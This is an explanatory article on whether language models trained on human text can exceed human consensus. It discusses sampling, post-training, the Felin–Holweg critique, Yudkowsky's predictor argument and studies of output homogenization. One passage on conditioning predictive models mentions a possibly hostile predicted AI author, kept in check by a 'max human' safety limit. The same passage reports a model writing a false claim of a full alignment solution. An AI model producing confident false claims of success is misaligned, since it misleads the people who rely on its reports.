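# Can an AI trained on human text go beyond human consensus?

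## How a model learns from human text, and what "beyond consensus" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of writing and then produces text one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Because people wrote so much of what the models learn from, some critics hold that the models can only return majority opinion, and that no such model could ever produce a true statement that most people, or most experts, don't already accept. The claim that models cannot go beyond consensus is loosely worded, because "cannot" and "consensus" can each mean several things.

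### Learning by predicting the next word

A model handles text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given any text, it scores every token in a fixed vocabulary as a possible next token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A separate routine then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again (Hydari and Iqbal, *The Token Not Taken*, 2026). After the words "The food was", for example, a model might put high probabilities on "delicious", "expensive" and "bland" (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, 2020).

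In pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the cross-entropy loss. At each position in the training text, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that lowering the average of these losses is equivalent to raising the probability the model assigns to the training text as a whole.

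This rewards a model for matching how often each answer appears in the text, as an invented example shows. Suppose the training text often mentions a skeleton from a peat bog, and the words "The skeleton's age in years is" are followed by 1,000 in 60 percent of passages, 2,000 in 30 percent and 6,000 in 10 percent. Treat each number as a single token. A model that has learned these exact shares has an average loss of 0.90. A model that puts 98 percent on 1,000 and 1 percent on each of the others has a loss of 1.85, worse than the 1.10 it would get by giving all three equal probability. Giving 6,000 no probability would make the loss infinite.

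Saunshi and colleagues state the general result that the loss has one minimum, where the model's probabilities equal the true ones. They add that no real model reaches it, because of limits on the data, on what the model can represent and on the training procedure. Pretraining still moves the model toward the training-data distribution, meaning the probabilities with which texts and their continuations occur in the data. That distribution includes minority answers, in proportion to how often people wrote them down.

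The consensus on a question is the answer that most people, or most experts where stated, hold at a given time. It can differ from the most common answer in the text. If most archaeologists accept 6,000 years but newspapers keep repeating 1,000, the expert consensus is the rarest figure in the text. The model's learned probabilities also depend on the preceding words, so after "The radiocarbon laboratory reported an age of", it may put most of its probability on 6,000.

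Real answers span many tokens and can be worded in many ways, so an answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) estimated these sums by asking models the same question repeatedly and grouping replies with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". When models that had only been pretrained answered in a word or a sentence, the most common answer's share of the replies roughly matched its accuracy. For example, most common answers that made up about 70 percent of replies were right about 70 percent of the time. Repeated sampling can therefore indicate how far to trust a model's most common answer, which a single reply does not show.

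### Mode, average, support and temperature

The mode of a distribution is its most probable answer, here 1,000 years. The average is 1,800 years, which no passage in the example gives. A model that draws from the learned distribution almost always returns one of the three written figures rather than the average, so it is inaccurate to say, as people sometimes do, that language models average human opinion.

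The support of a distribution is the set of all outputs with a probability above zero. In the example's training text, the support consists of three ages. The model's support is far wider, because softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a positive probability. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 sequences of twenty tokens, and a model of this type assigns each of them a probability above zero.

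Temperature is a setting that reshapes the probabilities before the routine picks a token. In the form given in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025), it raises each probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one again. Applied to the skeleton, with rounded figures:

| Temperature | 1,000 years | 2,000 years | 6,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
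| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1 in 60 million |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |

At a temperature near zero, the model nearly always gives its most probable answer, while at a temperature of one it samples answers in proportion to the probabilities it learned. Temperature does not change the ranking of the answers. At 0.1, the model almost never gives the minority figure, although its knowledge is unchanged.

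Two other common settings do reduce some tokens' probabilities to exactly zero. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total. Either cutoff can remove words that a person would have written, and *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) defines an exclusion rate to measure how often this happens in actual human text. These zeros come from the sampling routine, so whoever runs the model can remove them without retraining it.

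### What happens after pretraining

Current systems first learn from data that is no longer purely human, then go through further training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists public internet text, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. Post-training then turns the resulting model into an assistant. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes a first stage that produces a base model, which approximates the distribution of its corpus, and a second stage that refines the model for other purposes.

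One part of post-training is tuning on human preferences. People compare candidate replies and choose the better one, and the training makes replies like it more likely. Because people don't have to write the answers themselves, they can reward a reply they could not have produced, as *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) points out. The same process can narrow the range of a model's output. *Verbalized Sampling* attributes much of the narrowing to the raters, who tend to favor familiar text. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* instead attributes it to the training formula's penalty for moving away from the starting model, which it argues gives majority opinions too much weight.

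In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from human judgment or from a verifier. A verifier is a test that does not depend on what people believe, such as the rules of a game, a running program or a proof checker. With a verifier, an attempt can score highly even if it is unlike anything in the human record.

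Search uses more computation on a question without changing the model. The simplest kind draws many attempts and keeps one that passes a test. Researchers measure what this method can achieve by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the skeleton is really 6,000 years old, pass@1 at temperature one is 10 percent and pass@22 is 90 percent.

### Three readings of "cannot output"

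Read literally, a model "cannot" output a statement only if it gives that statement zero probability. This is true of almost no statements when truncation settings, which exclude unlikely tokens, are off. But a program that typed tokens at random would also give every proof and every discovery a nonzero probability, so a nonzero probability doesn't show that anyone will ever see the output.

A weaker reading concerns default output, which is what a model gives when asked plainly once, without search, checking or special prompting. Default output can be far narrower than what the model has learned. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose among three options with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. At temperature one, it chose them 98, 2 and 1 percent of the time. It wrote down the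 distribution almost perfectly when asked, but this was close to copying because the figures were already in the prompt.

Their test on American opinion surveys is more telling because the model had to supply the figures itself. They scored the error from 0 (a perfect match with the survey) to 1 (no overlap). The error was 0.46 when they pooled the model's replies as 100 different respondents, but 0.22 when they asked it once for the whole spread of opinion. The gap between the sampled replies and the target distribution also grew with post-training. In OLMo-2, a model family with a fully public training pipeline, the error on a set of simple sampling tasks rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.44 after the last of three post-training stages. A user who sees only single replies will therefore underestimate how much disagreement the model has learned.

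The most demanding reading of "beyond consensus" is that no feasible effort would both find the answer and recognize it as right. Whether repeated attempts find an answer depends on how likely the model is to produce it. An answer that turns up once in a million attempts needs about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of appearing, which a computer may well manage if the answers are short. But if a proof has 100 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will get the whole proof right only about once in 10^30 attempts, too rarely for blind repetition to find it.

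A small experiment in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) distinguishes this reading from the one about defaults. It used 29 school-level arithmetic problems that a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When sampled 64 times on each problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once. Its pass@1, the chance that a single sample is correct, was about 24 percent. The model could therefore produce the correct answers before reinforcement learning, though the choice of problems favored this result, because it included only problems the model could solve after further training.

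Recognizing the correct answer took no extra work in that experiment because the problems came with an answer key. There is no answer key for the skeleton's age. Twenty-two samples will probably include the true figure of 6,000 years, but nothing in them marks it as correct, and the most common answer would be 1,000. To identify the true figure, someone has to date the bone or at least have a reason to trust one source over another.

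### Two readings of "beyond consensus"

A system can go beyond consensus by finding out something nobody knew, by contradicting what most experts believe, or with a single result that does both. If it finds the prime factors of a large number that no one has factored before, it adds new knowledge without contradicting anyone. It contradicts most experts if it concludes that a standard date is wrong or that a conjecture most specialists trust is false.

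Answering a question nobody has answered and correcting an expert error pose different problems. Where nobody knew the answer, the training text has no answer to copy, but it also has no settled wrong answer pulling the output away from the right one. Where the experts were wrong, the model's most probable answer is likely to be their error, and its default output will tend to repeat it. Yet the correct view may already appear in the text as a minority opinion, with a probability of, say, 10 percent rather than one in a billion. The right answer can then be easier to find than when nobody knew it, but the system or its user still needs a reason to prefer it to the more common one. A model that disagreed with experts at random would also sometimes be right, but nobody could use its correct answers without a way to tell them from the wrong ones.

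### The imitation ceiling and the capability ceiling

The imitation ceiling is the best performance a system can reach when its outputs are selected only for resembling its training data. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives an early statement of the idea, that even a perfect imitator can outperform its source only in speed and consistency. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Transcendence* (2024) that the ceiling can be higher than the best single contributor's performance, because sampling at low temperature can act as a majority vote among many contributors.

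A system's capability ceiling is the best performance it can reach through any feasible use, including many attempts, search and further training on feedback. It is harder to measure. Pass@k with a large k is the usual stand-in, but *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns against equating it with what the model can in principle work out by reasoning. Training may also change the ceiling. Several studies found that, on fixed mathematics problems, reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports the opposite for models that use tools over several steps, where the trained model's lead over its base version widened as the number of attempts grew.

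Whether an AI trained on human text can go beyond human consensus therefore depends on what critics mean by "cannot". If they mean zero probability, the claim is false for any model that uses softmax. If they mean the model's default output, the claim is a matter of degree and has to be measured for each model, though post-training often pushes toward the common answer. If they mean the capability ceiling, the claim depends on what search and feedback can reach and on who or what can check the result. It may be false for a theorem that a proof checker can test in minutes but true, at least for a time, for a question whose evidence takes decades to arrive.

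## The argument that a model cannot exceed the consensus of its data

The argument that a language model cannot rise above majority opinion has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model learns the distribution of human text.
2. Its output tends toward the most common view in that text.
3. The most common view in the text is the consensus.
4. Therefore a model cannot output a truth that the consensus lacks.

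The conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. A model that tends to give common answers can still give rare ones. If it dates the bog skeleton to 1,000 years six times in ten, it will still date it to 6,000 years one time in ten. To conclude that a model cannot exceed the consensus, one must also assume that nothing distinguishes the rare true answers from the rare false ones. Two business-school researchers, Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, have made the fullest published case for that assumption.

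### Galileo and the model of 1633

In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that AI predicts from past data, whereas people form causal theories and act on them, and that only such theorizing produces genuine novelty. They regard a language model as a general translation device that turns one way of saying something into another. In their view, it can write new sentences, but these contain new knowledge only by an occasional fluke.

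Felin and Holweg's main example is an imaginary model trained on everything published up to 1633, the year the Inquisition tried Galileo for defending the view that the Earth moves around the Sun. Its training text would include Aristotle, Ptolemy's calculations and Sacrobosco's popular astronomy textbook, all of which put the Earth at the center. The Earth-centered system also predicted the planets' movements very well. Copernicus had published the opposing theory in 1543, but texts supporting the Earth-centered view would vastly outnumber his. Felin and Holweg argue that this model, if asked about Galileo, would answer that his view was delusional, because a model of this kind relies only on how often a claim appears in its training text.

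They also give the example of Tycho Brahe, the Danish astronomer, who published extensive claims about astrology as well. The model of 1633 would be far more likely to endorse Brahe's astrology than Galileo's astronomy, and it would have no way to discover its mistake. On this account, when a model states a truth, it does so because people happened to write the true claim more often than the false one.

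Felin and Holweg argue that even if a model is restricted to better sources, its output still reflects somebody's existing view. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, a system answers from documents that someone has selected beforehand, so its output reflects what the selected experts wrote.

Felin returned to the thought experiment in the debate *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026). He pointed to models trained only on texts from before a cutoff date, such as 1913, as a practical test of it. Felin writes that these models reproduce the dominant beliefs of their time, but his essay doesn't report any tests of them.

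### Flight, and belief that runs ahead of the data

Felin and Holweg use the Galileo example to make a more general point about what they call data–belief symmetry, the principle that the strength of a belief should match the weight of the evidence for it. They find this principle in AI and in Bayesian accounts of reasoning, in which a person updates a probability as evidence comes in. They argue that new knowledge often begins with an asymmetry, a belief that goes beyond the evidence or against it and leads its holder to produce new evidence.

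Their extended example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no bird heavier than about 50 pounds could fly, and concluded that people never would. The astronomer Simon Newcomb and the physicist Lord Kelvin also thought flying machines were impossible. Otto Lilienthal, a German pioneer, died in a flight attempt in 1896. Samuel Langley failed in front of a large audience in 1903, after which the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew that December. Anyone who had relied on the data and given extra weight to the most eminent experts would have confidently and wrongly predicted that they would fail.

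In a 1900 letter, Wilbur Wright described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". He and his brother divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. LeConte had looked at how much birds weigh, but the Wrights studied how birds position their wings in a turn. They built a wind tunnel, measured the lift of many wing shapes and found that some of Lilienthal's figures were too high. Their aircraft depended on measurements that no existing source contained.

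This is good evidence that some truths are out of reach until someone runs an experiment. It is weaker evidence about language models in particular, because a brilliant engineer confined to a library in 1899 would have lacked the same measurements. Symmetry between data and belief is also compatible with running the experiment, since a reasoner can keep its beliefs in proportion to the evidence and still test unlikely ideas. Suppose a person gives flight a 1 percent chance, a wind tunnel costs $1,000 and success is worth $1 million. The expected return is $10,000, so the tunnel is worth building even though the person thinks the attempt will probably fail.

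Felin and Holweg acknowledge that they chose the example opportunistically, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is delusional or ahead of its time. People face this difficulty as much as machines do. Many inventors were as certain as the Wright brothers but were wrong. The brothers differed from them because their wings passed the test.

In the 2026 debate, Karim Lakhani replied that the Wrights built on 30 years of earlier research and failure. He argued that most innovation recombines existing knowledge, which AI can do on a scale no person can match. He accepted that language models lack true causal reasoning, but thought the fair comparison was with fallible human experts. Felipe Csaszar replied that people, too, learn only from past experience. In an essay in Chatterji and colleagues, Felin objects that recombination explains too little, because the number of possible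 combinations is astronomical and most are useless. Felin holds that only a theory picks out the few worth trying.

Felin and Holweg extend their criticism to theories that treat the brain as a prediction machine, arguing that any system built to minimize surprise stays tied to its past. The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. It argues that at the level of description where an AI only predicts the next token, a person only predicts the next piece of sensory data, so calling an AI a predictor cannot show that people can reason and AIs cannot.

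Felin and Holweg also compare how much language children and models learn from. A child hears roughly 36.5 million words by the age of five, while the largest models of early 2024 trained on an estimated 13 trillion tokens. They conclude that people's output goes far beyond their input in a way that a model's does not. The figures show that children learn language from much less data, but they don't establish a limit on what a model can produce, because a learner that needs more data may still end up knowing things its teachers did not.

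### The pull toward the center

Peterson (2024) supports the premise that output tends toward the common view, although his concern is different. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* starts from the claim that language models learn from very diverse text but naturally produce output near the "center" of the distribution. Peterson asks what happens to a society that relies on them. If AI makes the central ideas easy to obtain, people may stop seeking out the rarer ones, and the range of ideas in circulation may narrow over generations. He calls this knowledge collapse, which differs from model collapse, in which a model deteriorates because it trains on the output of earlier models.

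In Peterson's simulation, members of a community either draw on the full range of true knowledge at full price or use a cheaper AI-assisted process. In the default setup, a 20 percent discount on the AI-assisted process left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount did. Members can notice that rare knowledge has become valuable and look for it, which prevents this loss of accuracy if they are well enough informed.

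This simulation assumes that the AI source is narrow. The figure of 2.3 therefore estimates the damage that narrow output could do and does not measure how narrow a real model's output is. "Center" makes sense here only as the region around the mode, since a model almost never gives the average. How strongly output concentrates there depends largely on choices made after pretraining, such as temperature and tuning on human preferences.

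Evidence from outside language modeling also supports this argument. Felin cites a 2025 study by Bonelli of venture capital investors who adopted machine learning and other predictive tools. These investors put more money into companies that resembled past successes and less into the unusual ventures that occasionally become enormous successes. But this finding is about how people use predictions, and an investor could in principle have used the same tools to find companies unlike any earlier success.

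McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, broadly supports Felin and Holweg but makes a less absolute claim. He attributes both the good and the bad performance of language models to their sensitivity to how often things occur in the training data. He places strategic tasks on a continuum, from those where the models are reliable to those where human thinking remains indispensable. A continuum fits the evidence better than the claim that a model cannot exceed the consensus of its data, because the pull toward common answers is a matter of degree.

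### What people write and what they believe

Counting the texts that existed in 1633 would be a poor way to measure what people believed that year. A consensus belongs to a particular time, but the texts include dead authors as far back as Aristotle, in the fourth century BC, as well as living ones. Each new summary of Sacrobosco's textbook would raise the share of Earth-centered text without adding an observation to support that view. Censorship distorts the count further. Felin and Holweg mention that Copernicus's book went out of circulation and that censors later altered it, which would have reduced its presence in the record whatever astronomers privately thought.

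The distortion can also favor a minority. People who think a machine is impossible seldom write at length about how to build one, so believers in flight probably wrote most of the technical literature on wings. The Wrights drew on several of these writers, including George Cayley, Alphonse Pénaud and Octave Chanute. A model trained on everything written up to 1903 might have treated flight as hopeless when continuing a newspaper editorial, and as an engineering problem when continuing an article in an aeronautical journal.

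The most common view in a model's training text matches the consensus only when the amount written for each view is roughly proportional to the number of people who hold it. Otherwise, a model that is perfectly faithful to its text will sometimes contradict most experts. This alone doesn't show that the model has improved on their view, since it may be repeating an error they abandoned long ago.

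### How a prompt changes the most likely view

The editorial and the journal article also show that a body of text has no single most common view. The ranking of continuations can reverse when the words before them change, as it did for the skeleton when the text mentioned a radiocarbon laboratory.

As an invented example, suppose the model of 1633 has learned from 1,000 passages, of which 950 put the Earth at the center of the heavens and 50 put the Sun there. Jupiter's moons, which Galileo discovered in 1610, appear in 19 of the Earth-centered passages and 30 of the Sun-centered ones. If a prompt doesn't mention Jupiter, the Sun-centered view has a probability of 5 percent. If the prompt discusses Jupiter's moons, that rises to 30 out of 49, or 61 percent, and the Sun-centered view becomes the most likely continuation, even though the user has not told the model which view to take or mentioned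 Copernicus.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, examine how far this technique can go. They call it conditioning, because the model predicts what would probably follow if a certain text existed. In one trial they gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", meaning the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The model continued with an article saying that there was no single solution. In a second trial, the heading also described the document as a technical report from ARC, the Alignment Research Center, and the model wrote an introduction saying that the report presented a full solution. Both trials used a temperature of zero, so the difference probably came from the change in the prompt rather than from random sampling.

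The second text contained no solution. The prompt had led the model to produce the kind of document in which an author claims success, and the claim was easy to write. Hubinger and colleagues caution that they could not tell whether the output was even the model's best attempt.

Conditioning can therefore recover views that a minority wrote down, including correct ones that the majority rejected, so a model is not limited to repeating the majority. But conditioning gives no reason to prefer the minority view, and Felin and Holweg's reply about selected experts is strong on this point. In 1633, the model would have written a competent horoscope if prompted to write as an astrologer, just as it would have made a competent case for a moving Earth if prompted to write as a follower of Copernicus.

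### Text as a record of the world

Much text records events that its writers often could not have predicted, but the argument so far has treated text as a collection of opinions. To predict text well, a model has to learn more than those opinions.

Yudkowsky (2023) makes the best-known statement of the point in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, observing that no law requires a predictor to be only as intelligent as the writer it predicts. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives a hash followed by the text that produced it. A hash function turns any text into a string of characters. It is easy to run forward, but a good one is designed to be practically impossible to reverse. To write a line, a person picks some text, lets a computer work out the hash, and puts the hash first. A model reading from left to right sees the hash and has to predict the text, which means reversing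 the function.

The training loss shows how large this difference is. Suppose the hidden text is eight random lowercase letters, which allows about 209 billion possibilities. A model that cannot reverse the hash can do no better than spread its probability evenly over them, for a total loss of about 26. A model that could reverse it would have a loss near zero. Training rewards the second model, even though the person who wrote the line could not have recovered the letters from the hash. If the writer had put the letters first, the model would only have to compute the hash from them, which is much easier.

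No one expects a language model to break hash functions this way, and Yudkowsky says the same of a similar example with large prime numbers, but both examples show that the training target lies above human ability. Ordinary text has the same property to a lesser degree. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, and a news story reports what happened on a certain day. A model that understood the subject better than the scientists or journalists did would predict these texts better than they could have.

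The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the same argument using the example of Tycho Brahe. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* describes an imaginary model that learns from texts written up to 1601 and has to predict each position of Mars that Brahe enters in his journal. Seen from the Earth, Mars sometimes appears to stop and move backward. Training would strengthen whatever parts of the model helped it predict these reversals. This would work even though Brahe never found the law that governs them, because the planet's motion determined the positions he recorded.

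A model can better predict Brahe's astrological claims by learning how he thought, and his measurements by learning how Mars moves. Felin and Holweg's argument works for text like the claims, but they overlook text like the measurements. The texts available in 1633 contained many measurements, some of which bore directly on Galileo's case. Johannes Kepler had used his Sun-centered tables to predict that Mercury would pass in front of the Sun on November 7, 1631. Pierre Gassendi watched it happen from Paris and published his account the next year. A model would have predicted reports like Gassendi's better by using Kepler's tables than Ptolemy's, even if many more pages followed Ptolemy.

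However, predicting the planets' positions would not have settled whether the Earth moves. In Brahe's system, the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, and with the right orbits, it predicts the same positions in the sky as a Sun-centered system. A model could therefore become excellent at predicting the position of Mars without containing anything equivalent to Galileo's conclusion that the Earth moves. The supplement's notes mention studies in which language models trained on orbital paths failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

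Training may also reward a level of performance that it does not achieve. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay objected that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a particular system will reach. They also disputed his claim that predicting internet text is harder than being a human, arguing that being a human has no fixed level of difficulty and that more intelligent people do better at it too. One of these critics still agreed with the basic point that the training target keeps rewarding improvement past the human level. The supplement likewise separates what is possible in principle from whether present architectures and data are good enough.

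### Why a perfect predictor may still write like a person

A defender of the original argument can accept all this and still object that the model's output is a prediction of human writing. Yudkowsky compares a model to an actress who plays a particular person and knows which mistakes that person will make. She need not be as error-prone as her character, but her performance still includes the character's mistakes.

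In the Mars example, the objection applies to the model's explanations but not to its predictions of new observations. If a user asks for Brahe's reading on a night he has not yet recorded, a perfect predictor gives the planet's true position, within the accuracy of his instruments. Nobody has that information yet, so the model has gone beyond what people know just by predicting text. If the user instead begins an essay of 1601 on why Mars moves as it does, the same predictor continues with the explanation an author of 1601 would probably have given. It may use a better account of the orbit in its internal calculations, but the essay will not contain it. To get that account, the user would have to collect many predicted positions and work out the orbit from them.

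Hubinger and colleagues compare the process that gathers training text to a camera pointed at the world, and treat the model as a predictor of what the camera will show. If the camera shows only the present, a user can get only what someone alive now might plausibly have written. If the user asks for a textbook that solves an unsolved problem, the model may produce a parody or fiction, because those are the most likely documents to have such a title today. The model might be able to do better, but the prompt would not elicit that ability.

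One way around this is to ask for a document from a future in which other researchers have had time to solve the problem, but earlier models handled future dates poorly. When Hubinger and colleagues asked one version of GPT-3.5 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, it often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. The results were inconsistent, and the model could reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same one dated 2100, so the researchers drew only a weak conclusion. They suggest that developers could train models on documents in date order, or label every document with its date and source, so that a model could interpret a future date more reliably.

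Even with these improvements, Hubinger and colleagues expect careful conditioning to stop at a level they call "max human", which is whatever a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable period, such as five years. If a user asks for something better, the model should predict that a machine wrote it. In 1990 an exceptionally strong game of chess would have come from exceptional human players, but by 2022 it would almost certainly have come from a computer. Hubinger and colleagues want to avoid requests beyond max human because the AI whose work the model predicts might be hostile to people. Their ceiling is therefore partly a safety rule, and a predictor used beyond it might produce superhuman work.

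People can go far beyond the consensus of their time. Galileo, Kepler and the Wright brothers did, and an excellent team working for five years will usually find things that nobody knew before. So even if a perfect predictor of human text could write only what a person could write, its output could still include new discoveries.

The remaining difficulty is predicting a discovery before anyone has made it. When the discovery follows from known facts, as in mathematics, the model has to do the reasoning or find a shortcut to the same result. It has to predict the outcome of an experiment if the discovery depends on one. A model writing the Wrights' wind tunnel report in 1899 would have needed an accurate enough representation of how air flows over wings to calculate the readings. Without that, it would spread its probability over many possible readings and print one of them. The result would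 look just like a report of real measurements, as GPT-3.5's introduction looked like the opening of a real solution.

### What survives of the argument

The argument is strongest as a claim about default output. If someone had asked the model of 1633 a single plain question about whether the Earth moves, it would probably have given the answer Felin and Holweg expect, because the great majority of the relevant text supported that answer and nothing in the question would have prompted a different one.

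The claim about what a model can reach at all is much weaker, because it also assumes that nothing outside the text sorts true outputs from false ones. Felin and Holweg make this assumption when they write that a language model has no access to truth through experiments. That is correct for a model that only produces text and receives nothing back, but not for a system that can run the programs it writes, submit its proofs to a checker or learn the results of the experiments it proposes. Such a system can select a true answer that the model gives once in a thousand attempts over a false one that it gives nine times in ten.

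Felin and Holweg's flat claim in 2024 that a language model cannot solve new problems has not held up. The notes to the supplement on Brahe record that AI systems have begun to do original mathematics and to outperform human mathematicians in some respects. Their success shows that the argument no longer describes the systems people use, though not that predicting human text would have been enough, since these systems also learn from scored attempts. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay had remarked that, by 2024, the limits of a model trained only to predict human text no longer mattered in practice. Felin and Holweg restricted their claims to past and current AI, and allowed that future systems might reproduce the kind of reasoning they consider human.

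Jessica Hullman, another participant in the 2026 debate, doubts that further training removes the limit so easily. She notes that common methods, including reinforcement learning, are not designed to move a model far from what it learned in pretraining, because large shifts tend to make its behavior less stable. She also cites several studies in which language models' ideas for innovations were less novel than people's.

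The disagreement is now mostly about fields where a test is slow or missing. Csaszar believes that AI can learn business strategy, but only with a clear signal of success, comparable to winning or losing at chess, which strategy has mostly lacked. He proposes to build one from forecasting tasks with known outcomes, ratings by human experts and tests of reasoning. Expert ratings would reintroduce the consensus, since a plan that most experts wrongly think foolish would score badly. Hullman thinks that past results may provide enough good examples to learn routine decisions, such as those about marketing campaigns. She writes that it is unclear what a set of correct answers would look like for large decisions that depend on doing something new.

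## How strongly language models converge on common answers

Researchers can test the premise that a model's output tends toward the most common view. In the opinion article *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) support this premise by arguing that language models mirror the dominant patterns in their training text, and that training amplifies those patterns while smoothing over minority views.

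Most experiments on the subject measure only how similar a model's answers are to one another, and similar answers need not be majority answers. For example, a model that said the bog skeleton was 6,000 years old every time would be contradicting most of its training text.

### Fifty answers to the same request

In the best-known experiment, *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. They sampled 50 replies from each model to each request, at a temperature of one. They compared the replies using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common.

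When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its replies had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Replies from different models were nearly as similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. The 50 most similar replies to a request came from about eight models on average. If each model had its own distinct way of answering, all 50 would have come from one model.

Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported that the 1,250 replies formed "just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They also tried min-p, a sampling rule meant to increase variety, but 61.2 percent of the pairs of replies still had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that developers would have to change how they train models.

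### How similar two different ideas look

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, partly with data that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. They object mainly to the baseline Jiang and colleagues used, which was the similarity of replies to unrelated requests (about 0.11). Any two sensible replies to the same request would score far above that, because they share a topic, language and conversational style.

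A fairer baseline is the similarity between two replies that answer the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor for time. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 percent of them exceed 0.8, depending on whether the researchers used a language model or a clustering algorithm to identify different ideas. A score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two replies express the same idea. The original pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs, so some convergence remains.

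The reanalysis also found a wider range of metaphors than the two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models and had a language model label what each reply compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the replies, a sculptor in 18.4 percent, a pickpocket in 16.4 percent and a weaver in 13.6 percent. Some replies contained several comparisons, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent. Another 33 comparisons, including a glacier and a candle, appeared less often.

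This long tail looks larger than it is because 132 replies, mostly from five of the models, offered several metaphors. Among the 617 replies that gave only one, 85.1 percent used the river, and the overall spread was equivalent to only 1.86 equally common metaphors. The original data was even more concentrated. In 2,150 replies from 43 of the original models, 90.2 percent used a river and only 3.3 percent used weaving. The reanalysis therefore corrects the description of the time metaphors and confirms that one answer dominates. But time is an unusually favorable example for the hivemind claim, because individual models varied their replies less on it than on any of the 11 other topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

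They also showed that rewording the prompt can make the replies more varied. They tested five rewordings, such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery or asking it to avoid the metaphor most language models would choose. All five increased diversity on most of the study's measures. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the replies that a labeling model could classify. However, the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the share of replies that the labeling model could not classify roughly doubled, so the rewordings may not have produced many new ideas.

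Jiang and colleagues posted a revision of their paper in October 2026, after the reanalysis. They still claim a pronounced hivemind effect and describe a secondary cluster of weaver metaphors. They acknowledge that the contrast between rivers and weavers may oversimplify creative expression, that embeddings may miss some of the variation, and that the study does not establish what causes the convergence.

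### Comparing models with people

People have compared time to a river since at least the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. If 80 percent of people asked for a metaphor about time would also choose a river, the models are reproducing human habits faithfully. Jiang and colleagues collected human ratings of the models' replies but no human replies to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human replies to three requests, but abandoned the comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

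*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, October 2026) compared how similar models' answers are with how similar people's answers are. It used 390 prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant2, a public dataset of conversations written by volunteers. Most prompts had about three human answers, and each of 23 models answered every prompt 50 times. The average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people.

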